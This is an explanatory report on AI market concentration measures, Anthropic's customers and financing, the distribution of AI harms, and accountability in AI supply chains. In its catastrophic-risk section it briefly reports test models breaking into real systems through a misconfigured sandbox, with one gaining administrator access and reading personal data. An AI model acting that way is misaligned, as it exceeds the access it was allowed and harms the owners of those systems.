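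Lenders are financing a growing share of the cost of frontier AI, often without lending to the developer itself. In a deal called Big Sky, a company created for the purpose borrowed $35 billion to buy chips, which it rents to Anthropic. It repays the lenders from that rent. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, has guaranteed most of the debt, and in October it announced a similar deal worth $63 billion. If Anthropic could not pay its rent, Broadcom would cover the loss up to the limit of its guarantees, and the lenders would bear the rest.

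## How concentrated is deployment, and why do the measures disagree?

Published concentration scores for parts of the AI industry range from about 490, a fragmented market, to 10,000, a monopoly, on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which US competition authorities use to judge mergers. The scores differ mainly because researchers count different things, such as models released, tokens, dollars or machines. Amazon and Google rent computers to Anthropic, own part of it, sell its models and compete with it, which suggests a highly concentrated industry.

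### Top-n share, HHI and Gini

Suppose five firms sell claims assistants to insurers, and their shares of sales are 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5%.

The top-n share is the combined share of the n largest firms. The top three have 40% + 30% + 15%, or 85%. The measure is easy to understand, but it doesn't show how the leaders divide their share. The top three would also have 85% if the largest firm had 61% and the next two had 12% each.

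The HHI takes that division into account by squaring each percentage share before adding them up:

*HHI = 40² + 30² + 15² + 10² + 5² = 2,850*

Squaring the shares gives large firms much more weight, so the leader contributes 1,600 points and the smallest firm 25. If the leader had 61%, the next two 12% each and the last two 8% and 7%, the score would be 4,122. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. For the original five firms, that number is 3.5.

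US authorities now treat a market as highly concentrated when its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is above 1,800. The threshold was also 1,800 from 1982 to 2010, then 2,500 until 2023, as *The Same Ledger, Different Verdicts* (2026) explains.

The Gini coefficient measures inequality. It is 0 when all firms are the same size and approaches 1 when one of many firms has nearly everything. One way to calculate it is to rank the firms from smallest to largest and multiply each share by its rank:

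*Gini = 2 × (1×5 + 2×10 + 3×15 + 4×30 + 5×40) ÷ (5 × 100) − 6 ÷ 5 = 0.36*

The Gini and the HHI can move in opposite directions. If two firms have 50% each, the HHI is 5,000 and the Gini is 0. If 20 small firms then enter and take 0.1% each, the original two are left with 49% each. The HHI falls slightly, to about 4,800, because the leaders' shares are smaller. The Gini jumps to 0.89, because most firms are now tiny compared with the leaders.

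### From models to machines

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculates market concentration (HHI) for each layer of the AI supply chain, using data up to July 2026. Concentration rises steeply the further a layer is from the user.

| Layer | Largest suppliers | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models, by tokens used on OpenRouter | 19% for the largest developer | 1,149 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% for three firms | 1,410 |
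| Software for designing chips | 74% for three firms | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI processors | About 57% for the largest of three firms | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory | About 90% for TSMC | 8,100 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet machines, which print the most advanced chips | 100% for the Dutch company ASML | About 10,000 |

Some of these scores are minimums because Akimitsu doesn't square figures that combine small suppliers, which amounts to assuming that each supplier is tiny. The cloud score is also only a rough guide to AI. It uses revenue from all cloud infrastructure, so a supermarket that rents storage for its stock records adds to Amazon's share just as an AI developer does.

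When Akimitsu counts models released instead of tokens used, the score for developers falls to about 490 for 2025, equivalent to about 20 equal-sized firms. But this measure counts every release equally, so a developer that publishes five versions of a little-used model counts five times as much as one that publishes a single model used by a billion people. The low score shows that many organisations can build such models, but not that customers divide their work among them.

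The same releases look far more concentrated when Akimitsu groups developers by nationality. In 2025, Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models (48%) and American ones released 68 (41%). The squares of those two shares add up to 3,985. The other 17 models could add at most about 110 points, if they all came from one country, so the score for 2025 was about 4,000.

Akimitsu's headline figure by nationality is higher, at 5,539, but it is for 2026 and covers only 23 models released by July. A split of 16, 6 and 1 among three countries would produce exactly that figure. Moving one model from the first country to the second would lower it by 340 points, so the 2025 figure is much safer to use.

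A concentration score by nationality treats OpenAI and Anthropic as one actor, although they compete for the same customers, so it is a poor guide to prices. It is more useful for judging political risk, because a government can cut off foreign access to its companies' models, as the US did in June.

### Tokens or dollars

Token counts give cheap and expensive models the same weight. Suppose four developers each process a quarter of all tokens, but one charges $10 per million and the others charge $1. The HHI is 2,500 when measured in tokens but about 6,100 when measured in dollars, because the expensive developer receives 77% of the spending.

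*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) found a similar contrast in OpenRouter's own records. Its data cover each anonymous account's spending and token use from January 2024 to April 2026, and include 380 trillion tokens across open-weight and closed models.

| OpenRouter, HHI for developers | First week of 2024 | Mid-April 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
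| By tokens | 1,509 | 1,117 | −26% |
| By requests | 1,765 | 1,565 | −11% |
| By dollars spent | 1,996 | 3,436 | +72% |

The market became less concentrated when measured in tokens but much more concentrated when measured in dollars. By April 2026, the concentration score in dollars was three times the score in tokens. The dollar score was equivalent to a market of about three equal-sized developers, and the token score to one of about nine.

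Price explains much of the gap. Open-weight models processed 48% of the tokens but accounted for 15% of the spending, so a token from a closed model cost about five times as much on average.

Borri and colleagues also calculated scores for individual models. Measured by spending, the model score was only 959, barely changed since 2024, while the developer score had reached 3,436. Customers were evidently spreading their money over several models from the same few developers. Only 35% of the ten models with the most spending were still in the top ten 12 weeks later, compared with 80% of the top ten developers. A ranking of models therefore suggests more competition between companies than there is.

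OpenRouter processes only about 2% of the world's tokens by the economists' estimate, and its customers are mostly programmers. But the token and dollar scores come from the same customers in the same week, so a biased sample cannot explain the difference between them.

This also weakens Akimitsu's conclusion that the model layer is the least concentrated. That conclusion relies on a token score of 1,149. The dollar score from the same platform is well above the 1,800 threshold and not far below the score for high-bandwidth memory.

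### A market that changes within months

Token shares on OpenRouter are also unstable. Aubakirova and colleagues found that two DeepSeek models handled more than half of all open-weight tokens in late 2024. A year later, five to seven models shared that traffic. By late November 2026, a single DeepSeek model had about 40% of all tokens. That share alone would have added about 1,600 points to an HHI, more than the whole market's HHI in July.

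A company can also lose share while it grows. Closed models from the leading US developers processed 0.34 trillion tokens a week on OpenRouter in January 2025 and 13.2 trillion in July 2026, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). Their use grew nearly 40-fold, but total traffic grew about 110-fold, so their share fell from 64% to 23%.

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of prices and competition among companies that sell access to models, estimates that the HHI for that market fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026. OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34%, while DeepSeek's rose from zero to 13% in 18 months. The study calls the market "moderately concentrated" because it applies the old threshold of 2,500 for high concentration. Under the current threshold, the market is highly concentrated.

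HHI scores are higher for consumer chatbots. If ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were the only chatbots, Sensor Tower's estimates of their monthly users in May 2026 would give an HHI of about 4,200. Adding the billion users that Meta has claimed for Meta AI would lower it to about 3,000. Neither figure is a good estimate, because many people use two assistants and the totals leave out Chinese products, but the difference shows how much the HHI depends on which products the researcher includes.

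### What a map of dependencies can measure

Cen and colleagues built a network from public documents to map who depends on whom, which market shares do not measure. Their program searches Google for news about deals and partnerships, month by month from November 2022 to October 2026. A language model reads each page twice and records who supplied, funded or worked with whom. The researchers tried to check 50 of these records by hand. They fully confirmed 45, found an error in one, and could not check the other four, for instance because the page had disappeared.

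Removing duplicates and organisations that rarely appear left 4,520 organisations and about 37,500 links. Google had the most established links, followed by Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. A separate ranking, which places suppliers above their customers, put TSMC at the top. US federal agencies, the US military and Uber were near the bottom because they mostly buy from others.

The researchers then measured concentration among companies, using each company's share of all links in place of a market share.

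| Type of link | Companies | Share of links held by the top tenth | Gini | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,677 | 80% | 0.84 | 200 |
| Chips and computing | 740 | 86% | 0.88 | 540 |
| Models | 1,204 | 85% | 0.87 | 360 |
| Data | 559 | 71% | 0.76 | 260 |

The network is extremely unequal by its Gini but looks fragmented by its HHI, for the same reason as in the example with 20 small entrants. Thousands of companies appear in only a few deals, which raises the Gini, but even Google has too small a share of the links to produce a high HHI.

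The two measures also show opposite trends. Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration is rising, because the Gini and the top tenth's share have both increased since 2023. But they also report that the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same HHI has risen, which by their definition means lower concentration. The most likely explanation is that many small companies have joined the network.

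None of these scores measures market power. Anthropic's $110 billion contract with Amazon counts as one link in a given month, the same as a software firm's small pilot project. Cen and colleagues expect that weighting companies by revenue would make the network look more concentrated. The search also relied mainly on English-language pages, so it probably missed many links between companies outside English-speaking countries.

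The map is more useful for finding companies that would be hard to replace. Cen and colleagues divided the network into clusters of organisations with many links to each other, then counted each organisation's links to other clusters. In chips and computing, Nvidia had the most such links, with 165, followed by AMD with 48. In models, OpenAI had 213, Google 177 and Anthropic 168. Companies in many parts of the industry can therefore turn to several prominent model developers, but to only one chip designer with comparable reach.

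### Anthropic's customers

A developer can also depend on its customers. Anthropic had about 11,900 customers that each spent at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, up from about 1,500 at the end of 2025, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. By September, more than 1,900 were spending at least $1 million a year, and about 250 at least $10 million.

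Financial Express reports from the prospectus that no customer provided more than 10% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The five largest together provided about 25%. If their shares were equal, each would have 5%, and together they would add 5 × 5², or 125 points, to an HHI of Anthropic's customers. If two had 10% each and a third had nearly all of the remaining 5%, the five would add about 225 points. Both results are very low.

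Losing those five customers would still hurt Anthropic. They accounted for a quarter of nine months' revenue, or $8.3 billion, an average of about $1.7 billion each. In the third quarter alone they brought in about $3.6 billion, while Anthropic's operating loss was under $0.6 billion. Muppidi and Hirsch point out in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business* that many customers have no long-term contract and could cut their spending at any time. Much of Anthropic's computing bill, however, is fixed for years, a mismatch the HHI doesn't measure.

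However, dependence on single customers has decreased. In 2025, the two largest customers each provided 12% of revenue, according to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*.

Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, reports in *Anthropic* that the 11,900 large customers brought in $26.1 billion over the year, or 74% of revenue, and that about 40 million smaller customers brought in the other 26%. The percentage agrees with Anthropic's published accounts. Revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and about $2.0 billion in the last quarter of 2025, for a total of $35.3 billion, of which $26.1 billion is 74%.

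| | Large customers | Smaller customers |
|---|---|---|
| Number | About 11,900 | About 40 million |
| Revenue over 12 months | $26.1 billion | $9.2 billion |
| Average per customer | $2.2 million | $230 |

The $230 is close to the price of a year of Claude Pro at $20 a month, although the smaller group also includes firms that spent tens of thousands of dollars. The $2.2 million average is not typical either, because it would be $1.5 million at most without the five largest customers.

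The measures also conflict for this customer list. About 0.03% of Anthropic's customers provide 74% of its revenue, which implies a Gini of at least 0.74, so revenue is very unequally distributed among customers. But the five largest add no more than 225 points to the HHI, so no single customer dominates.

Sales channels are much more concentrated than customers. The marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft together handled 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, so at least one of them handled 16% or more, a larger share than any customer provides. Anthropic warns investors that these companies could favour their own models. Buyers could still get Claude directly from Anthropic, but many firms prefer to buy through a cloud supplier they have already approved.

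### Tasks

Anthropic reports that the ten most common tasks on Claude.ai, its chat product, made up 24% of use in November 2025 and 19% in February 2026. If those ten tasks had equal shares, their contribution to an HHI of tasks would have fallen from 58 points to 36. Use of Claude.ai was therefore not heavily concentrated in a few tasks, even in November.

The fall may mean that people found more uses for Claude, or that new users brought different needs. It could also reflect programmers moving their work from chat to Claude Code. The top-ten share also depends on how finely Anthropic divides work into tasks. Merging "fix faulty code" and "write new code" into one task would raise the share even if people used Claude in the same way.

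AI can be used for a wide range of tasks even when few companies supply it. For example, a law firm, a school and a hospital may use Claude for completely different work and still depend on the same company.

### How much choice do customers have?

Concentration alone does not show whether a market is competitive. Akimitsu cites the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that a market can become concentrated because efficient firms win customers. Measured concentration also depends on how the market is defined. OpenRouter's totals combine interactive fiction and software engineering, but a bank that needs a programming agent cannot use a roleplay model. If only two models pass the bank's security review, its market has an HHI of at least 5,000.

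Evidence that the market is competitive starts with customers switching between models. On OpenRouter, 70% of accounts use at least two developers' models, and the average account uses more than five models. Leadership also changes quickly. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in business customers for the first time in April 2026, according to Ramp data in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Michael Levine, chief financial officer of the digital-asset firm Fireblocks, told Axios that nobody can make a three- or five-year bet in this market, because a competitor may overtake everyone else.

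The average price that OpenRouter customers paid per token also fell by about half between January 2024 and April 2026, although part of that drop may come from customers moving to cheaper models and reusing stored text.

Integrators can also switch to open-weight models. The programming tool Cursor built its Composer 2.5 model on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, and American hosts offer the newer Kimi K3 on computers in the United States. A developer that raises its prices too far risks losing customers to such models, at least for work that doesn't need the best model.

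The evidence for switching is weaker than the 70% suggests. In the latest month of OpenRouter data, only 36% of applications used two or more models, and the typical application sent all its tokens to one. An account may try several models but build its product on only one of them. Price competition between hosts also looks weak in the short run. Borri and colleagues compared hosts of the same open-weight model on the same day, adjusting for each host's usual traffic, and found that a lower price brought no measurable gain in use.

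Some businesses would struggle to switch suppliers suddenly. ITPro reports that in a survey of 500 US executives by the automation company Zapier, 47% said their firm would stop functioning properly if its main AI supplier cut off service the next day. Zapier sells software that connects businesses to other services, so it benefits from such worries. But Jan Karstens, the technology chief of the automation firm Avantra, also said that when Fable 5 was shut down in June, teams that had planned for losing a supplier barely noticed, while the rest had to scramble.

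A supplier can also become a competitor. Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI after Anthropic launched Claude for Legal in the same market, according to a Forbes report cited by Sacra. Spellbook had a real alternative, but it moved to another of the few large developers, which could also start selling legal software.

According to Akimitsu, competition authorities have focused mainly on the models themselves. In 2023 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority reviewed the market for general-purpose models and considered computing power only as a barrier to new developers. US authorities only recently began to examine the links between models and the cloud. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission studied partnerships between cloud companies and developers, including their effect on access to computing power. Both the British and US inquiries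 were studies, not rulings against a company.

In October 2025, the CMA went further with Google, designating it as having "strategic market status" in search and search advertising, which allows the CMA to impose special rules. The CMA did so because it considers Google's position substantial and entrenched. According to Cen and colleagues, the designation covers AI Overviews and AI Mode, the AI features inside Google's search engine. Google can offer its models to people who came only to search, an advantage that its share of tokens or model releases does not reflect.

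Such measures can do little about the most concentrated layers. ASML is Dutch, TSMC is Taiwanese, and China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in chips. Akimitsu argues that governments therefore contest these layers with export controls and subsidies instead of competition law.

Akimitsu also explains why a cut in supply is a greater danger than a high price in some of these layers. A rise in an input's price raises the product's cost in proportion to the input's share of that cost. If gallium made up 0.1% of a chip's cost, doubling its price would raise the chip's cost by only 0.1%. But a manufacturer that cannot get gallium cannot make the chip at all. China required licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024.

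On balance, the customers of model developers can choose between models, especially for routine work that several cheap ones can do. They have fewer options for the most demanding work, and the high concentration of spending suggests that many pay extra for a few developers' models. The developers have the least choice of suppliers. Spellbook could move from Anthropic to OpenAI, but both companies need advanced chips, and only ASML sells the machines that print them.

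## Who bears the harms, and are they the people who benefit?

An externality is a cost that falls on people outside a transaction. If a factory's smoke dirties the neighbours' washing, neither the factory nor its customers pay to wash it again. The tenant in the insurance example is in a similar position when the assistant misreads the policy, because the tenant had no part in the insurer's decision to buy the assistant.

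The same person can gain from AI in one way and lose in another. A graduate may write job applications with a free chatbot while employers who use the same chatbot hire fewer graduates. Gains and losses therefore have to be compared separately for each harm.

### Recorded incidents

Most public records of AI harm start with news reports. People send the AI Incident Database mainly news articles, along with some legal filings, academic articles and social media posts, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). The database's editors accept alleged harms and near misses as well as proven harms. The OECD's monitor groups news reports about the same event, and also lists "hazards", meaning events that could plausibly lead to harm. One entry, *Bank of England Warns of Financial Stability Risks* (2026), covers a warning about AI share prices and notes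 that no harm had occurred.

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined these two databases with a third, the AIAAIC Repository. Removing duplicates and reports without actual harm left 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026. A Claude model read each record and identified who had provided or deployed the system and who was harmed. Its labels agreed closely with a person's on a sample of 100.

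The people harmed are often not the system's users. In November 2024, for example, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%, and the sites had no say in how Google ranked them. Users can be harmed too. That same month, Google's Gemini chatbot told one of its users, a student, to die.

The records are less helpful on deployers. About 43% of the incidents involve malicious use, such as fraud, and nearly half of those have no named provider or deployer. The databases also use "deployer" differently from the law. The AI Incident Database lists Meta as a deployer, along with hackers who exploited one of its AI systems, while Allmendinger and colleagues follow the EU definition, which excludes private users.

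Companies rarely report incidents themselves. Of 1,901 incidents that the researchers could compare with US companies' filings to investors, the companies had reported 33. The filings at least mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, but only 2% of harms to society such as disinformation. Companies have to tell investors about risks to the company, and Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that harms spread across the public seldom cost the company anything.

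Some developers also earn money from customers who break their rules. Anthropic estimates that 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be violating its usage policies or commercial terms, according to The Indian Express (2026). That is $1.7–2.3 billion of its $33.2 billion in revenue. Some of these customers may have harmed nobody, for instance if they only resold access.

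None of these counts gives a rate of harm. If two chatbots each make one dangerous mistake per million conversations, the one with a billion conversations a week makes 1,000 such mistakes and the one with ten million makes ten, although they are equally safe. Journalists are also more likely to write about a famous chatbot's mistakes. OpenAI is linked to more incidents than any company in the filings study except Alphabet, but that may reflect only its size and fame.

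Press-based records also over-represent sudden, visible harms. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, cautions that slow harms such as growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produce an event that anyone reports. Many recorded incidents do not involve frontier AI, including a large number involving Tesla's driver-assistance system.

### Young workers

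The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from the US payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work AI could do or speed up.

Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the most exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (89 workers instead of 110 for every 100 at the start). A year earlier, the shortfall was 15%.

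Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms grew. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people tend to hand Claude whole tasks.

The size of the gap depends on what the researchers hold constant. In a separate comparison, young workers' employment growth differed by 18 percentage points between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations. Adjusting for the share of people in each occupation who have degrees halved this to 9 points. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well left 8 points, which was no longer statistically significant. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the whole gap. They point out that education could be a rival explanation, or part of how AI affects jobs, since models are good at the kind of knowledge that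 universities teach.

The main rival explanation is interest rates. Using monthly unemployment insurance claims, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) found in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* that the risk of unemployment in exposed occupations began rising in early 2022, at about the same time as US interest rates and months before ChatGPT's release. Once they accounted for interest rates, the period after the release explained almost nothing more. In 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles, they also found that people who graduated from 2021 onwards were less likely than earlier graduates to enter exposed jobs, and these gaps also opened before ChatGPT.

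This is strong evidence that the problem didn't begin with ChatGPT's release, but weaker evidence about what has happened since. Unemployment claims don't include graduates who have never had a job, and these records end in October 2025. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the gap still widening in 2026, long after interest rates had peaked. Their result also barely changed when they adjusted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates.

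Studies of individual employers avoid some of these problems. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) uses records of when firms adopted AI programming tools, together with purchasing cycles set in advance, to separate the tools' effect from other reasons for hiring less. Large adopters hired fewer early-career software engineers from outside but did not dismiss more staff. The candidates they turned away may have found work at smaller firms. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites Humlum and Vestergaard's finding that AI adoption was not the main cause of falling early-career employment in Denmark.

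AI therefore probably reduces junior hiring at some large companies, but nobody knows how much of the 19% it explains. Employers gain where software costs less than a salary. Some young people gain too. Frank and colleagues found that graduates whose courses had covered more material that language models can handle got their first jobs faster after ChatGPT's release.

Economists would not count all of this as an externality in the strict sense, because the loss comes through the labour market, where the salary one person loses is money someone else saves. The applicants still have almost no say, since someone who is never hired can't vote in that workplace's union and may not know why the job disappeared.

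### Neighbours of data centres

A data centre serves users around the world, but its noise, water use and any pollution from its power supply are local. The effect on electricity bills depends on who pays for new power stations and lines. If a utility spends $100 million a year to supply a data centre that pays $70 million, spreading the other $30 million over 250,000 households would add $120 a year to each bill. If the data centre paid $110 million instead, each bill could fall by $40 a year.

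Isabel Nissley, environment reporter for the Ohio radio station WVXU, says that data centres are driving up energy costs across the state and that residents fear they will have to cut other spending (*Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio*, 2026). Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that Black-led groups in Memphis have challenged pollution from xAI's data centre, and that data centres are more likely to be in communities of colour. These accounts explain why people object, but they do not measure how much data centres have added to household bills or damaged anyone's health. Data centres also run video streaming and ordinary business software, so only part of the harm comes from AI.

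On 3 November 2026, voters in ten US states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Many stopped short of an outright ban. The most common kind capped a site's electricity demand, typically at 25 megawatts, and others imposed a pause, for example of 180 days. One Kansas measure imposed a ten-year ban on sites that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026).

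Opponents of data centres won by large margins despite having far less money. In Perry, Ohio, 87% of voters approved restrictions. Mother Jones cites an estimate by the group Data Center Resistance that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1.

Many residents got to vote on data centres only after officials had approved them. In Piqua, Ohio, city commissioners approved a $1 billion data centre for Meta in 2025 through an emergency vote, which let them skip the usual three readings. A year later, residents banned data centres larger than 25 megawatts and removed three commissioners, according to WYSO's *Across Southwest Ohio, voters pushed back against data centers* (2026). Work on Meta's site had already begun, and the city does not know whether the ban affects it.

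Blocking a project can also be expensive. The developer Thor Equities is suing the city of Urbana, Ohio, over rules that would have stopped its data centre. It has offered the city $50 million to settle the case and allow construction. WYSO reports that continuing the case could cost Urbana more than $100 million in damages.

Tom's Hardware reported that more than 300 local bans on data centers across the United States had delayed only three projects, with a combined capacity of 2.3 gigawatts, while companies expected to open 38 gigawatts by 2027 (*AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections*). Limits on new sites may benefit the owners of existing ones, who would face less competition and could charge higher rents.

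Host communities can also benefit. The Ohio Chamber of Commerce's research foundation estimates past and planned investment in the state's data centres at $40 billion through 2030, and cites jobs and tax revenue as benefits. Whether a household benefits overall depends on how much of that money stays in its town and how much its bills rise.

### Savers and taxpayers

People who have never used a chatbot may still have money in AI through a pension fund that owns technology companies' shares or bonds. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) of 26 November, the financing of AI is growing very fast and is "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". This makes trouble in one part of the financial system more likely to spread to another.

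The Bank expects the large cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025 and about 8% of all bonds from financially solid companies. It puts their total debts and other commitments above $4 trillion, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Many of these commitments are leases or guarantees for separate companies that do the borrowing, as in the Big Sky deal, so they don't appear as debt in the cloud companies' accounts. This makes it hard for lenders to tell how much a company could owe if demand for AI is lower than expected.

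A fall in AI shares could hurt people who own none of them. In July, the Bank of England found that a hypothetical sharp fall could lower British GDP by up to 2.2 percentage points, according to LBC's *Rapid AI advances increasing financial stability risks, Bank of England warns* (2026). Lower output would mean less tax revenue and probably fewer jobs. Even without a crash, heavy borrowing for AI may be raising interest rates for governments and households.

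The Bank did not predict a crash, and some of its evidence is reassuring. Companies on the Nasdaq lost more than $4 trillion in market value in one week in November, but prices partly recovered and the fall had little effect on other markets. AI investment has also supported economic growth, and savers who owned technology shares gained while prices rose. The Bank of England attributes most of the rise in British borrowing costs to energy prices and a resilient economy rather than to AI.

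Savers have little control over this exposure. An index fund buys a company's shares because the company is in the index, whatever the saver thinks of AI, and Anthropic's founders hold most of the company's votes. Taxpayers depend on regulators for protection, but regulators also want banks to lend more. On the day of its warning, the Bank proposed cutting British banks' capital requirements by 0.3 percentage points, according to Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026).

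### Organisations that share a model

If thousands of organisations use the same model, one fault can affect all of them at once. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI supply chains lack the backups and separable parts that help other industries isolate a failure. It also lists "homogenization", where many organisations come to make the same decisions and mistakes, as one of the ways these chains cause harm.

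Suppose ten employers use AI to sort applications, and each system wrongly rejects 10% of qualified people. If the systems' errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject a given qualified applicant is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If all ten employers use one model that makes the same mistakes every time, they all reject the same 10% of qualified applicants, even though each employer's error rate is unchanged. Real cases fall in between, because different models make some of the same mistakes and employers give the same model different instructions.

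The self-driving car company Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles after one of them was involved in an accident in October 2023, as Allmendinger and colleagues describe. Cruise's system was not a general-purpose language model, but the problem was similar because every car ran the same software, so a dangerous fault in one was a danger in all of them. Sharing software also had an advantage, since one correction could repair the whole fleet.

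A shared model can also become unavailable, as when all of Fable 5's customers lost access in June 2026. A business with two model suppliers could still lose both at once if both suppliers rent computers from the same cloud company. The business's own customers usually cannot prepare for an outage, because they don't know which model it uses.

### Catastrophic risk

A catastrophe caused by AI could harm people everywhere, including the roughly four in five who, according to Microsoft's figures, do not use it. A few companies make the decisions that affect this risk and receive most of the profits. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that its technology could pose existential risks to humanity. It also acknowledged that attracting customers depends on releasing more capable models, and that stronger safeguards can delay those releases.

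Suppose a new model would earn its owners $100 billion but carry a one-in-1,000 chance of a disaster costing the world $200 trillion. The expected cost to the world is $200 billion, twice the owners' gain. But if the owners would bear only 1% of the damage, their own expected cost is $2 billion, so releasing the model looks profitable to them.

Defenders of rapid development reply that the benefits may be worldwide too. If the same model led to medical advances worth $150 billion to patients, the total gain would be $250 billion and the release would be worth the risk on average. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how large the benefits are and how likely disaster is, and there is little evidence on either. Some people would also reject the calculation because it lets a few companies put everyone else at risk without asking them.

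The evidence for catastrophic risk comes from tests and smaller incidents. In one case that Anthropic disclosed, a testing environment run by another company was supposed to be cut off from the internet but wasn't. Four of Anthropic's models broke into real computer systems during exercises that lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, and an early model gained administrator access and read someone's personal information. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic blamed the faulty setup and found no evidence that the models had deliberately evaded oversight. The owners of those systems were harmed by Anthropic's research without having agreed to take part. The incident was far smaller than a global disaster and gives no basis for estimating the chance of one.

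A warning in a prospectus is also weak evidence that a harm is likely, because companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. But the warning makes it hard for Anthropic to dismiss the danger as something only outsiders believe in.

Worldwide medical gains from AI are also still mostly a forecast. An AI-designed drug has to pass trials before it helps many patients, and people in poorer countries may then be unable to afford it. The measured benefits are more ordinary, such as the value American consumers put on their chatbots.

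### Gains, exposure and influence

In the table, "no data" means that there is an argument or people's own accounts, but no measurement.

| Group | Gains | Exposure | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers and their owners | Revenue and valuable shares | Losses if demand falls; fines and lawsuits | High: they decide what to build and release |
| People who use AI | Worth about $97 billion to US consumers in 2024 | Errors and harmful answers; no data on rates | Can switch products |
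| People harmed by others' use of AI | No data | Part of the 9,001 recorded incidents; no data on rates | Mostly complaints and lawsuits afterwards |
| Young applicants for exposed jobs | Faster job searches for some graduates | A 19% shortfall in US employment; no data on AI's share of it | Almost none over hiring |
| Neighbours of data centres | Investment and tax revenue; no data per household | Bills, water and pollution; no data on the cost per household | Votes, mainly on future projects |
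| Savers and taxpayers | Growth and higher share prices; no data on the gain per person | Up to 2.2 percentage points of British GDP in a hypothetical crash | Indirect, through funds and regulators |
| Organisations that share a model | Time saved; effect on profit unclear | Faults and outages at the same time; no data on their cost | Can pay for a second supplier |
| Everyone, in a catastrophe | Possible medical and other advances; no data on a worldwide gain | Possibly the whole world; no data on the probability | Very little outside the countries that regulate developers |

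## Who can be held responsible when a deployed system causes harm?

People harmed by someone else's use of AI mostly have to seek redress through a complaint or a lawsuit. They first have to identify a person or company responsible for the harm, which is difficult when several companies each did only part of the work.

### The problem of many hands

Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, described this difficulty in government and called it the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a policy that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for it. Blaming whoever is in charge, or everyone together, misrepresents what each person did.

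The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computers in 1996, as one of four barriers to accountability. The others are treating software bugs as unavoidable, blaming the computer as if it were a person, and owning software while refusing liability for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) revisits all four.

Nissenbaum was writing mainly about teams that made a product and then sold it. In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) argue that the problem is now harder because separate companies keep running their own parts after the sale. Each company can usually see only one or two steps along the chain, a limit they call the "accountability horizon", and typically nobody controls the whole chain.

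When the updated model in the insurance example leads to wrong refusals, the insurer can say that it bought the assistant from specialists. The software firm can say that Anthropic changed the model, and Anthropic can say that the software firm wrote the instructions and chose when to switch. All of these statements are true. Even a careful investigation may not settle who is responsible because, as *Position is Power* (2025) points out, each company that adds standing instructions to a model can see only its own. When one company retrains another's model, Hopkins and colleagues compare the result to a blended soup, whose ingredients nobody can separate again.

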